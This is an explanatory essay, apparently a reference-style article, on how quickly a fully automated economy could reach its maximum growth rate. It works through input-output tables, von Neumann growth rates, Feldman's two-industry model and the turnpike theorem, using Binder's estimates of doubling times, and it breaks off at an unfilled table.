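# How fast an economy could shift to automated growth: the limits set by moving resources into machinery, materials and energy

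## Background: an economy that uses machines to build more machines

In an automated industrial economy, machines would do all the work of production, including making more machines. No such economy exists. Economists and AI researchers study the idea because such an economy would escape a limit that every economy has had so far, which is that factories can make more equipment but not more people to run it. If robots and computers could run the equipment, an economy could reinvest its output in factories, power stations and robots, which would then produce still more of them. Some writers call a fast version of this process an industrial explosion.

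Such an economy would have a maximum growth rate that depends on how quickly its equipment can reproduce itself. Today's economies could not start at that rate because they mostly make food, housing, medical care and other things that people use. They would first have to enlarge the industries that make machinery, metals, buildings and power. The most detailed estimate of how long this would take comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving.

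### Why labour limits growth

A workshop with ten machinists and ten lathes gains a little from an eleventh lathe, which spares somebody a wait during repairs, but almost nothing from a twentieth. The same holds for a whole country. As *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains, capital accumulates as output grows but labour does not, and the scarcer of the two limits output. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. Between capital and labour it is currently no higher than one, which is too low for investment alone to keep growth going. Rich countries have grown mainly by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

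If factories can make robots for physical tasks and computers for mental ones, they can supply a worker for each new machine. In the simplest model, output is *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek interpret *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output and a share *d* of its machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate *sA* − *d*. With *A* at 0.5, *s* at 60% and *d* at 6%, the growth rate is 24% a year. It does not fall as machines accumulate, because the number of workers grows too.

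The argument is older than the current wave of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, credit an early version to the economist Robin Hanson, whose 2001 model had growth rising from 4.3% to about 40% a year. In their own model, investment builds AI workers as well as ordinary capital. Output grows by more than 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, if the computing needed to replace one worker costs $15,000 and the economy invests a fifth of what it makes. At ten times that cost, the same formula would require the economy to invest everything it makes to reach the threshold. The $15,000 excludes the cost of a robot body and rests on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, for which the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

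Models of this kind have a more basic weakness for predicting timing. They assume a single good that can be either eaten or installed in a factory, but a real economy cannot turn food into machine tools.

### Stocks, flows and the input-output table

A steel mill's furnaces, rolling machines and buildings are capital goods, which are used to produce other things. The ore, coal and electricity that the mill uses up are intermediate inputs, and so is its steel when a carmaker buys it. A car is a consumer good if a family buys it for its own use, but a capital good if a taxi firm uses it to produce rides.

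Suppose the mill sells $100 million of steel a year and owns plant worth $150 million. Sales are a flow, measured over a year, while plant is a stock, measured on a given day. Dividing the stock by the flow gives the mill's capital-output ratio, here 1.5. The plant also wears out, or depreciates. The appendix to Binder's series gives typical rates of 10% to 20% a year for equipment and 2% to 4% for structures. If two thirds of the mill's plant is equipment, its owners must spend between $11 million and $22 million a year to replace what wears out. To make a tenth more steel, they need another $15 million of plant, and then a tenth more ore, coal and power each year.

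An input-output table lists such purchases for every industry. The one below describes an invented economy, in billions of dollars a year.

| Seller ↓ / Buyer → | Mines and power | Steel | Machinery and building | Consumer goods and services | New capital | Households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and power | 5 | 40 | 15 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 200 |
| Steel | 5 | 10 | 45 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
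| Machinery and building | 10 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 250 | 0 | 330 |
| Consumer goods and services | 10 | 5 | 20 | 215 | 0 | 920 | 1,170 |
| Wages, profits and taxes | 170 | 40 | 220 | 820 | | | 1,250 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 330 | 1,170 | 250 | 1,000 | |

Each column of the table lists the inputs an industry uses. For every $100 of steel it makes, the steel industry buys $40 of ore and power, $10 of steel, $5 of spare parts and $5 of services such as accountancy, and the remaining $40 goes to wages, profits and taxes. Each row shows who buys an industry's output. Of the $1,250 billion of output that is not used up in making other products, households consume $1,000 billion and $250 billion becomes capital, so the savings rate, the share of this output that the economy invests, is 20%.

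The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, as Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter essay for general readers. The latest detailed American table covers about 400 industries in 2017, and companion tables record each industry's equipment and structures. To represent an automated economy, Binder replaces the human labour in each recipe with robots, computing and the electricity to run them, and leaves everything else as it was in 2017. That is a strong assumption, since managers designed those recipes around human workers and human wages. Binder expects redesign to make growth faster, though fixed recipes also leave out the rising cost of mining poorer ores.

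Growth rates in this literature are usually continuous, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate. Output doubles in one year at a rate of 0.69 (69%) a year, and in 23 years at 3% a year. Small rates add up to more than they seem to. Moll and Imas (2026) point out in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an economy growing at 4.7% a year is twice as rich after 15 years.

### What today's factories make

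The invented economy has a capital stock of $3,000 billion, of which 6% wears out each year. Replacement takes $180 billion of the $250 billion invested, so the stock grows by 2.3% a year. If capable robots came on the market and households agreed to give up half their consumption so that the economy could build them, the savings rate would jump to 60% on paper. But the $500 billion that households gave up would consist mostly of meals, clothes and haircuts, and the machinery and building industries could still produce only $330 billion a year. They would have to expand before other industries could, and they would need their own products to do so.

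The real American economy is similar. Its people consume about four-fifths of its output, Binder estimates, and most investment replaces worn-out capital. The second part of Binder's series puts private investment at about 18% of GDP, and investment in structures, equipment and housing at about 13%. Binder says the economy produces too little of the goods used to make other goods. Machinery makes up 1.1% of current output and primary metals 0.6%. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery would make up about a sixth.

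These proportions give some reason to think the shift could be fast. An industry that is 1% of the economy can double without drawing much from the other 99%, provided that other industries make things it can use. Electricity is harder to expand because the industry is already large and each new plant requires a lot of capital.

### The premise of full automation, and the range of forecasts

All of this assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do every task production needs for less than human wages. Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to this, and gives no date for it. The calculations cover what would happen after that point and leave out any further invention. They also treat tasks that might be hard to automate as a temporary obstacle, a judgement disputed by economists who study such "weak links".

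Forecasts of growth run from almost no change to a doubling every year. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add roughly 1% to American GDP over a decade. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) now puts his estimate at 1% to 1.5%, because he expects firms to profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. The 69 economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, expected American growth of about 2.5% a year, somewhat above official projections. Moll and Imas consider 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and rates above 10% extremely unlikely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios without giving their probabilities. In the most extreme,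 growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work and no rapid advance in robotics. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth by the end of the century is about as likely as not. At the top of the range, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots could at first double in number in about a year. Binder finds a similar doubling time for total output, but only once the economy has changed its mix of industries; the first doubling from today's starting point takes several years.

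Much of this spread comes from different premises. In 2024, Acemoglu used the same formula as the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel but got very different results because his inputs differed from theirs, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Binder goes further and argues that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. That seems true of Acemoglu's forecast. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains would need "something close to AGI", meaning AI that matches people in all areas, and he doubts that it is near.

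It is less clearly right for the economists in the survey. They also considered a scenario, to which they gave a 14% chance, in which robots by 2030 can do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Their median forecast for growth in that scenario was 3.5% a year, and their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Even at 7%, an economy takes ten years to double. The scenario specifies what the robots can do but not what they cost, so it stops short of full automation. Still, some respondents argued that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, an objection that would also apply under full automation. Such objections are about the physical economy, so they can be tested against engineering evidence and industrial history.

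Calculating what is physically possible also doesn't show how likely it is to happen. The forum post introducing Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), rightly makes this point about the whole series. Governments might ban the robots, or owners might prefer to consume the proceeds rather than reinvest them.

### Why measure physical output and not GDP

GDP adds up different goods and services by their prices, which works well as long as relative prices change slowly. Suppose an economy produces 100 machines and 100 haircuts, each selling for $1. Automation then raises the number of machines to 1,000 and cuts their price to 10 cents, while the number and price of haircuts stay the same. Output has grown 5.5-fold at the old prices but 1.8-fold at the new ones. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them widens as the price of machines falls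 further.

Binder therefore measures physical output, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, and does not convert the results into GDP. Physical units suit the question because a new factory needs a certain amount of steel whatever steel costs. The tables are still in dollars, with values at 2017 prices standing in for quantities. Industries also grow at such different speeds that no single date marks the doubling of the whole economy. Binder uses energy production as the closest thing to an overall measure, because every industry needs energy.

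Physical output and GDP can also diverge even when the statistics are accurate. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which machines fully replace labour in making capital goods, while consumer goods still need people. If capital accounts for a third of the cost of consumer goods and the capital stock grows at 0.6 a year, consumption grows at only 0.2 a year. It grows more slowly still if machines are a poorer substitute for people than this case assumes. Moll and Imas make the related point that measured growth is roughly an average of growth across industries, weighted by spending on each. If machinery output doubles within a year, it adds about two percentage points to GDP growth if machinery takes 2% of spending, and about fifty if it takes half. Machinery output could therefore double every year while GDP growth stayed in single digits, so long as machinery remained a small part of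 spending.

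## The highest sustainable growth rate and the industries it requires

Even an economy whose people consumed nothing would use up some of its output, such as ore, steel and electricity, in production, and some to replace worn-out equipment. Only the remainder would add to its capacity. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth rate such an economy could sustain, and Binder applies his method to Leontief's tables. This maximum growth rate, or von Neumann rate, depends on the methods that industries use and not on their current sizes.

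### How the calculation works

*The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from an accounting identity. If households consume nothing and there is no foreign trade, industries use up their output as intermediate inputs, replace old capital with it, or install it as new capital:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is a list of what each industry produces in a year. *A* is a table with a row for each good and a column for each industry that uses it, and is unrelated to the *A* in the one-good model. The entry in the steel row and car column is the dollars of steel that carmakers use up per dollar of cars produced. Multiplying the table by the list of outputs gives *Ax*, the total of each good that industries use up in a year.

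*B* has the same layout, but each entry is the stock of a capital good, in dollars, that an industry must hold for each dollar of yearly output. Each column adds up to the industry's capital-output ratio, which was 1.5 for the steel mill. *D* gives the capital goods that each industry must buy every year as replacements. It is a separate grid because trucks wear out faster than buildings. The growth rate is *g*. For output to grow by a tenth in a year, capital must also grow by a tenth, which takes new capital worth a tenth of *Bx*. The problem is to find the largest *g* that some possible list of outputs can sustain.

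An economy with two industries, machinery and power, is small enough to solve by hand. Machines are the only capital, and nothing wears out. To produce a dollar of machines a year, the machinery industry needs $1 of machines and uses up $0.20 of power. To produce a dollar of power a year, the power industry needs $3 of machines.

Suppose the machinery industry produces $100 of machines a year. To do so, it needs $100 of machines and $20 of power a year, and the power industry needs another $60 of machines to supply that power. The economy holds $160 of machines and builds $100 more each year, so it grows at 100/160, or 0.625 a year, and doubles in 1.1 years. Power makes up $20 of the economy's $120 annual output, or one sixth. In symbols, if *M* is annual machinery output and *g* is the growth rate, then *M* = *g* × (1 + 3 × 0.2) × *M*, so *g* = 1/1.6.

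Any other division of the $160 of machines gives slower growth, because the power stations would supply either more or less power than the factories need. If power stations held $120 of the machines and machinery factories only $40, the factories would build $40 of machines a year. The stock would grow by 25%, and four-fifths of the power would go unused. If the factories held $130 and the power stations $30, the $10 of power produced would be enough to build only $50 of machines. The stock would grow by 31%, and most of the factories' machines would stand idle.

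The same holds for hundreds of industries, although finding the right proportions takes a computer. The mix is an eigenvector, here a list of outputs that can all grow at the same rate, so their proportions never change. If every industry depends on every other, at least indirectly, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that exactly one such mix requires no industry to produce a negative amount. Industries that supply nothing to the makers of capital goods, such as hairdressing, drop out of the mix.

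Wear and working hours also affect the rate. If a tenth of the machines in the example wore out each year, growth would fall by 0.1, to 0.525. Running every machine for twice as many hours would halve the capital needed for a dollar of output and double growth before wear to 1.25. Longer hours would not change the power that goes into each machine, so they alter *B* and *D* but not *A*.

### The American estimate

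For the recipes in *A*, Binder uses the 2017 American table, keeping the 398 goods that have a matching industry. The capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so each detailed industry gets the capital-output ratio of the broad one it belongs to. Separate records of about 60 types of asset show what the capital consists of, such as metalworking machinery, trucks or warehouses. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry depends on but does not own. These raise the capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

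Two further industries supply the robots and computing that replace human labour. The first makes robots in plants like car factories, using a mix of the inputs that go into machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers earning $70,000 a year each, because it runs almost all the time. Replacing each dollar of yearly wages therefore takes about 10 cents of robot. The second industry runs data centres, because every automated job needs computing, whether or not it needs a body. A server and its share of the data centre cost $425,000 and replace about 130 workers, which adds about 5 cents for each dollar of yearly wages.

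| Use of equipment | Yearly growth rate, free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Existing shifts, no idle machines | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency utilisation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At the expected cost, output doubles in 1.2 years with equipment used as it is now, and in 0.88 years at emergency utilisation, where equipment runs around the clock except for maintenance. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between emergency utilisation and continuous running (the last row), which is out of reach because equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out. The rates are based on machines wearing out at the same yearly pace however hard they run. If wear rose in line with output, the emergency rate would be about 2.5 percentage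 points lower and the continuous rate about 9 points lower.

At their expected cost, robots and computing reduce the growth rate only slightly. Binder writes in the later essay that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not affect growth significantly, but the table shows it cutting the rate by about two-fifths. Output would still double in about two years. A cut of this size is to be expected, since at ten times the cost, replacing a dollar of manual wages takes about $1.50 of capital, as much as the steel mill needs to make a dollar of steel. A tenfold error in the cost of computing is plausible because the figure depends on the same very uncertain estimate of the brain's computation that Erdil and Besiroglu used.

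More abstract models give results in the same direction. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone may not be. The exact rates are less certain, and the table leaves out several factors that would lower them. On Binder's assumptions, construction delays and the rising cost of ore and fuel together lower the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.59, and household consumption lowers it further.

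### What the fastest-growing economy makes

The same calculation gives the maximum-growth mix, the proportions between industries that allow the maximum growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares this mix with today's output, measuring both in 2017 dollars.

| Industry | Share in the maximum-growth mix | Share of output today | Increase in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 17.1% | 1.1% | 16-fold |
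| Primary metals | 6.7% | 0.6% | 11-fold |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4% | 1.0% | 6.4-fold |
| Electronics | 6.4% | 1.1% | 5.8-fold |
| Construction | 19.5% | 4.7% | 4.1-fold |
| Motor vehicles | 6.2% | 1.8% | 3.4-fold |
| Robots | 1.4% | – | – |
| Data centres | 0.5% | – | – |

The six established industries in the table make up about a tenth of output today and 62% in the maximum-growth mix. Robots and data centres together account for less than 2%. The economy would mostly have to build ordinary equipment for robots to operate, and the buildings around it. Services to households hardly affect the result, and Binder notes that whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters makes no difference to how fast this economy can grow.

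The industries' shares of output depend on prices. In the two-industry example, power stations need three times as much capital per dollar of output as machinery factories do. If investors can earn 62.5% a year by building more factories, they will build power stations only if they can earn the same return there. This requires the price of power relative to machines to rise to 1.875 times its old level. Power would then be 27% of output by value instead of one sixth, although the economy would have the same factories and power stations. The growth rate would also be the same, because repricing a good changes its value as an input and as an output in the same proportion.

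That argument requires each row of the table to describe a single product, and even 398 rows are too few. A row for semiconductors treats a dollar of memory chips and a dollar of motor-control chips as interchangeable. If one product within a row is much harder to make than the rest, the calculation averages that difficulty over the whole row, which hides a shortage that would stop a factory.

Averaging also affects comparisons between countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using tables with only 45 industries. These coarser tables lower the American rate from 0.61 to 0.54, because broad industries blend producers that need a lot of capital with others that need little. Binder sets aside Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and Britain, where the capital data look faulty. Rates in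 the other 16 countries average 0.54 and range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, which means doubling times of about 1.8 to 1.0 years. Germany's large machinery industry does not raise its rate, because the calculation uses the amount of capital and materials each industry needs, not its current size.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the American result comes from a quirk of American data. It supports the method less strongly, since the countries use similar techniques and accounting. Binder could not find detailed enough tables for developing countries, where production uses more labour and might need less capital.

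### A shortcut through the manufacturing accounts

Forethought reached a doubling time of about a year with much simpler arithmetic. Davidson and Hadshar divide the value of American manufacturing's plant and equipment by the value that manufacturing adds in a year. They give these values as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion for 2022, and conclude that capital could reproduce itself in about two years.

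Forethought's figures for value added and capital are in the wrong units, which makes both too small by a factor of a thousand. Manufacturing value added in 2022 was $2.67 trillion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* table. The capital figure must be in trillions too. Construction firms alone have $458 billion of capital, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reprints the bureau's figures by industry, and the total for all private nonresidential capital is $33.7 trillion in the bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*. The error doesn't affect the ratio between Forethought's two figures, which is about $0.49 of value added a year for each dollar of capital.

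Treated as a continuous growth rate, 0.49 gives a doubling time of 1.4 years, which is shorter than two because new equipment starts producing before the doubling is complete. But the ratio ignores wear and leaves out the capital that manufacturing's suppliers need. In the two-industry economy, for example, machinery factories add $0.80 of value a year for each dollar of machines, which suggests a growth rate of 0.8, but the maximum is 0.625 because power stations also need machines. American manufacturing also makes a great deal of food, fuel and medicine, which can't be used as machinery.

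Davidson and Hadshar make rough adjustments to get from two years to one. They lengthen the estimate because factories take time to build and robots cost money, and shorten it because robots could run the machines day and night and AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. They raise this to between one and two years because the economy would need new factories to build robots at that pace, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They give this second estimate less weight. This seems right because a robot's earnings at human wages show how profitable it would be to make, but are weak evidence of how fast anyone could build the factories.

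The agreement with Binder's calculation is weak confirmation, because both calculations use the same national accounts and, according to Forethought's note, Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt suggested the approach.

### Old recipes and redesigned ones

Redesigned methods would raise these rates, as Binder expects, but the rates may be too high because the entries in *B* come from the net capital stock, from which accountants have already deducted past wear. A furnace halfway through its life might be valued at half the price of a new one while producing as much steel. An economy that doubled every year would have to buy nearly all its furnaces new. If new machines cost 1.5 times their value in the accounts, growth in the two-industry example would fall from 0.625 to 0.42. Binder does not correct for this error, which is smaller where old machines produce less than new ones. A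 young capital stock would also need few replacements for some years.

The third part of Binder's series estimates that redesign would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, for doubling times of four to eight months. It considers only methods that firms already use or used in the past. The rates below assume emergency utilisation, robots and computing at their expected cost, and shorter construction delays than today's.

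| Production methods | Yearly growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without goods and services needed only by human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus better management, cheaper capital and more labour per machine | 1.28 to 1.41 | about 6 months |
| Without goods and services needed only by human workers, plus the most comparable older methods | 1.12 | 7 months |
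| All comparable older methods, plus better management and cheaper capital | 1.69 to 1.84 | 5 months |

Binder is most confident about the savings from removing human workers. An automated mine needs no canteen, payroll department or head office, and its trucks need no cabs. The largest saving comes from offices.

Better management would bring ordinary plants closer to the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant does. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the measured spread in productivity, since the rest reflects location, pricing and errors in the data. The effect on growth is modest, partly because half of the assumed gain comes from saving labour, which is already cheap.

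Cheaper capital could matter more. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billion-fold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. The machine would do almost all of its work after it had become a negligible part of the total, so a cheaper machine that wore out sooner would be a better investment. The calculation's limits on how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment are largely guesses. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated them, and Binder says that they are not based on empirical figures. He argues that the total is more reliable than its parts, because much equipment has a core that engineers cannot thin out, such as a foundation that must bear a certain load.

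Firms would also use more labour with each machine, since robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage. Binder models this with an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. Economists have estimated that elasticity from small changes in wages, but Binder applies it to a 92% fall. In the model's solution, half the industries cut their equipment per dollar of output by more than half and more than double their use of robots and computing. Binder warns against taking these numbers too seriously.

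Binder finds that the growth rate the American economy could sustain if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. As wages rose, firms replaced workers with equipment, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed per dollar of output. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little equipment may therefore support faster growth than a modern one. Binder tests this by letting the model choose among methods actually used in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 of the 398 goods. Each method comes with all its inputs, so a 1972 aluminium smelter must also use 1972 construction methods.

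Binder matches the most comparable goods across years in physical units such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and those goods alone bring the rate to 1.12. Other goods, mostly machinery, can only be compared by inflation-adjusted sales, which works only if the price index captures how much better a 2017 machine is than a 1987 one. The 1947 data also have gaps, so the model uses 1963 data for the types of equipment in each industry. For every year, it uses 2017 figures for how much harder plants could be run.

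A rate of about 1 a year therefore has reasonable support, provided that delays can shrink as much as Binder assumes. A rate close to 2 depends on the price-based comparisons and on Claude's guesses about equipment. Binder also did not recalculate the cost of depleting ores and fuels for the redesigned economy. That economy would use a different mix of raw materials and, at these growth rates, would reach the poorer deposits sooner.

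## How long the shift from today's industries takes in the models

How long an economy takes to reach its maximum growth rate depends on how large its machine-making industries are at the start. The simplest model of this problem is almost a century old.

### Feldman's two industries

The Soviet engineer and economist Grigory Feldman published the model in 1928, during a debate over how the Soviet Union should industrialise. The Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis arrived at the same model independently in 1953. Most Western economists learned of Feldman's work from Evsey Domar, who revived it in 1957. In an article translated in *National Income and Its Growth*, Feldman reasoned that production speeds up when capital in the industries making producers' goods increases relative to capital in the industries making consumers' goods. According to Hagemann (2022), in *Feldman and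 the Strategy for Economic Growth*, Feldman concluded that an economy must give priority to investment in capital goods before it can grow faster.

The model has a machine industry and a consumer industry, and both need machines. A new machine can go to either industry, but it can't be moved once installed. Workers are plentiful. Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, writes that these conditions roughly fit a large, poor country with surplus labour and little access to foreign trade, such as the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Full automation would also remove the shortage of workers, because production would no longer need them.

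Suppose such an economy makes $10 billion of machines and $90 billion of consumer goods a year. Each dollar of yearly output requires $1.50 of machines, and nothing wears out, so the machine industry holds $15 billion of machines and the consumer industry $135 billion. If all new machines go to the machine industry, its output grows at a continuous rate of 1/1.5, or 0.67 a year. It reaches $19 billion after one year, $38 billion after two and $74 billion after three, while consumer output stays at $90 billion. Total output doubles when machine output reaches $110 billion, which takes 1.5 × ln 11, or 3.6 years. It doubles again 1.55 years later, when machine output reaches $310 billion.

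| Share of new machines sent to machine-making | First doubling of total output (years) | Second doubling (further years) | Consumer output at the first doubling ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.60 | 1.55 | 90 |
| Half | 5.38 | 2.94 | 140 |
| A quarter | 7.52 | 5.32 | 165 |
| A tenth | 10.40 | 10.40 | 180 |

The bottom row shows an economy whose industries keep their present proportions. Its growth never speeds up, because machine-making never becomes a larger part of the economy. In the other rows, the first doubling takes longer than the second because the growing industry starts small.

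A government in this economy cannot simply decide to save more. As Weitzman points out, the savings rate at any moment depends on how many machines each industry already holds, and the authorities can change it only over time, by choosing where new machines go. If they want a higher rate, the best policy is to send every new machine to machine-making until the two industries reach the right proportions, and to divide machines between them after that. The time this takes is

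capital-output ratio × ln(desired ratio of machine output to consumer output ÷ starting ratio).

In the example, raising the savings rate from 10% to 30% takes two years, and raising it to 50% takes 3.3 years. Households in the background section's invented economy offered to give up half their consumption at once, but in Feldman's model the economy would need time before it could use that offer.

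If people keep consuming as much as they do now, perfectly mobile machines would not shorten the first doubling. The consumer industry would still need all $135 billion of its machines, so the doubling would still take 3.6 years. Mobility helps only if people consume less. If they halved their consumption and half the consumer industry's machines could switch to making machines overnight, machine output would rise from $10 billion to $55 billion and total output would double in 1.55 years.

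Real capital is somewhere in between. Machine tools can't bake bread, but Weitzman argues that Feldman's model exaggerates how rigid capital is, since a large part of industry makes fuel, chemicals, transport and electricity that all industries use. A steam turbine can power a lathe as easily as a sewing machine. He therefore adds a third industry for raw materials, which can switch customers without moving any equipment. *Simple Equations of the Fel’dman Model* (2019), a set of notes for a course on Russian economic history, similarly suggests that dividing an economy into two separate industries may make sense early in development, when the links between them are weak. In a modern economy those links are strong, as input-output tables show. But diverting electricity from sewing machines means making fewer clothes, so this flexibility again requires people to give up some consumption.

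### A small automated sector inside a large economy

Binder begins with a simpler calculation of his own. Investors put a fraction *f* of today's GDP each year into a separate automated sector, which buys what it needs from outside and reinvests everything it makes. The old economy stays the same size. If *K* is the automated sector's capital, *Y* is today's GDP and *g* is the maximum growth rate, then the yearly increase in *K* is

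*gK* + *fY*.

The term *gK* is growth from the sector's own output, and *fY* is the money coming in from outside. Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*fY*/*g*) × (exp(*gt*) − 1).

Binder counts total output as doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. He takes this to require capital of *kY*, where *k* is the capital-output ratio of the whole economy. Setting *K* equal to *kY* and solving for time gives

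*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*f*).

Feldman's economy, where all new machines go into making machines, is a special case with *g* = 1/1.5, *k* = 1.5 and *f* = 10%. The formula gives the same 3.6 years for these values.

Binder finds that output doubles in about five years if *f* is 13%, roughly what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing, and in about twelve years even if *f* is 0.1%. The table below shows the pattern for a capital stock worth three years' GDP, a round figure chosen for illustration.

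| Maximum growth rate | Years to double, investing 13% of GDP | Investing 1% | Investing 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year | 6.9 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| 0.6 a year | 4.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 1.0 a year | 3.2 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

Cutting the investment from 1% of GDP to 0.1% makes the sector a tenth as large at every date. Growing at 0.6 a year, it takes 3.8 years to make up the difference. The growth rate has a stronger effect because it sets the pace of the whole process. Halving it from 0.6 to 0.3 adds 2.4 years when investment is high and ten years when it is low.

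The estimate is cautious because it uses the national ratio of capital to GDP, which includes houses and shops that the automated sector would not build. A sector that reinvests all its net output and grows at 0.6 a year must produce 60 cents of net output a year for every dollar of capital, so its net output would equal today's GDP once its capital reached 1.67 years' GDP. Using this lower ratio shortens the time at 13% of GDP from 4.5 to 3.6 years.

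Another simplification works in the opposite direction, making the shift look faster than it would be. The formula treats a dollar of investment as a dollar of whatever the automated sector needs, which is the same flaw as in the models with a single good. That is reasonable for a very small sector, which can buy its lathes and transformers on the open market with little effect on supply. It is much less reasonable at 13% of GDP, because most of that money now pays for houses, offices and vehicles, and the firms that make them cannot all deliver machine tools next year.

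### The 71-industry model

To deal with this, Binder calculates the path industry by industry, using the 2017 American tables. He uses 71 broader industries because the 398-industry version made the calculation impractically slow. He solves it as a linear programme, a standard technique for finding the best plan when every limit is a sum of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers.

An imaginary planner starts with the capacity that each industry has today. At each moment the planner chooses how much of every industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build in each. Output can be anything from zero up to the installed capacity. Every good must also satisfy a material balance:

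*Ax* + replacements + new capital + household consumption + net exports ≤ *x*

As before, *x* is the list of outputs and *Ax* is the inputs that industries use up. In the steel row, for example, the total steel that goes into car bodies, replacement girders, new factories and exports cannot exceed what the mills produce. The planner can let an industry shrink as its equipment wears out but, in the basic version, cannot dismantle the equipment and use it elsewhere.

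Binder tracks each industry's capacity separately rather than inferring its capital from its output as in the calculation of the maximum growth rate. He does this because the planner may want to run a factory for longer hours, or leave it idle when its product is worth less than the inputs needed to make it.

Household consumption of each product stays at today's level, and net exports stay fixed. Existing trade continues, but all additional output comes from American factories and is reinvested in the United States.

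The planner aims to have as much capacity as possible at the end of the plan, in the proportions of the maximum-growth mix. Extra capacity outside those proportions does not count, so doubling the number of steel mills without adding power stations would not improve the plan's score. Binder defends this aim with the turnpike theorem, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow published in 1958 and Lionel McKenzie later developed. The aim would otherwise look arbitrary, since no society wants machine factories for their own sake.

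### The turnpike theorem

The name "turnpike" comes from toll roads. On a long enough trip, it is faster to detour to a turnpike and leave it near the destination than to take the direct route. For an economy, the turnpike is the maximum-growth mix. If the plan is long enough, the quickest way to produce a large amount of almost any product is to move to that mix, keep to it while the economy grows, and switch to the desired product at the end.

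Suppose, for example, that a planner in Feldman's economy wants the highest possible consumer output in a given year, and keeps it at $90 billion or more until then. With a one-year plan, there is no time to build machine factories first, so all new machines should go to the consumer industry, whose output reaches $97 billion. With a three-year plan, sending all new machines to the consumer industry throughout gives $110 billion, while sending them to machine-making for the first year and a half and to the consumer industry afterwards gives $117 billion. With a ten-year plan, sending them to the consumer industry throughout gives $157 billion, while starting with machine-making gives nearly $3,000 billion.

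In every plan longer than 1.5 years, the switch comes 1.5 years before the end. So for the first eight and a half years of a ten-year plan, a planner who wants shoes behaves just like one who wants machines. This is why Binder says the choice of aim hardly matters over a long period. It matters more over the three or four years of the first doubling, and the dates below assume a planner who is planning for the long run. Someone who only wanted to double electricity as soon as possible could probably do so somewhat earlier, but growth would be slower afterwards.

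### How soon electricity doubles

Binder solves the model for three scenarios. In the first, labour is free and factories run for their current hours. In the second, factories keep those hours, but robots and computing replace labour at their expected cost. The third is the same as the second, except that factories run at emergency utilisation. He measures progress by the output of utilities, which are mainly electricity but also include gas distribution and water.

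| Scenario | Maximum growth rate with 71 industries | Years until utilities reach 2 times today's output | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
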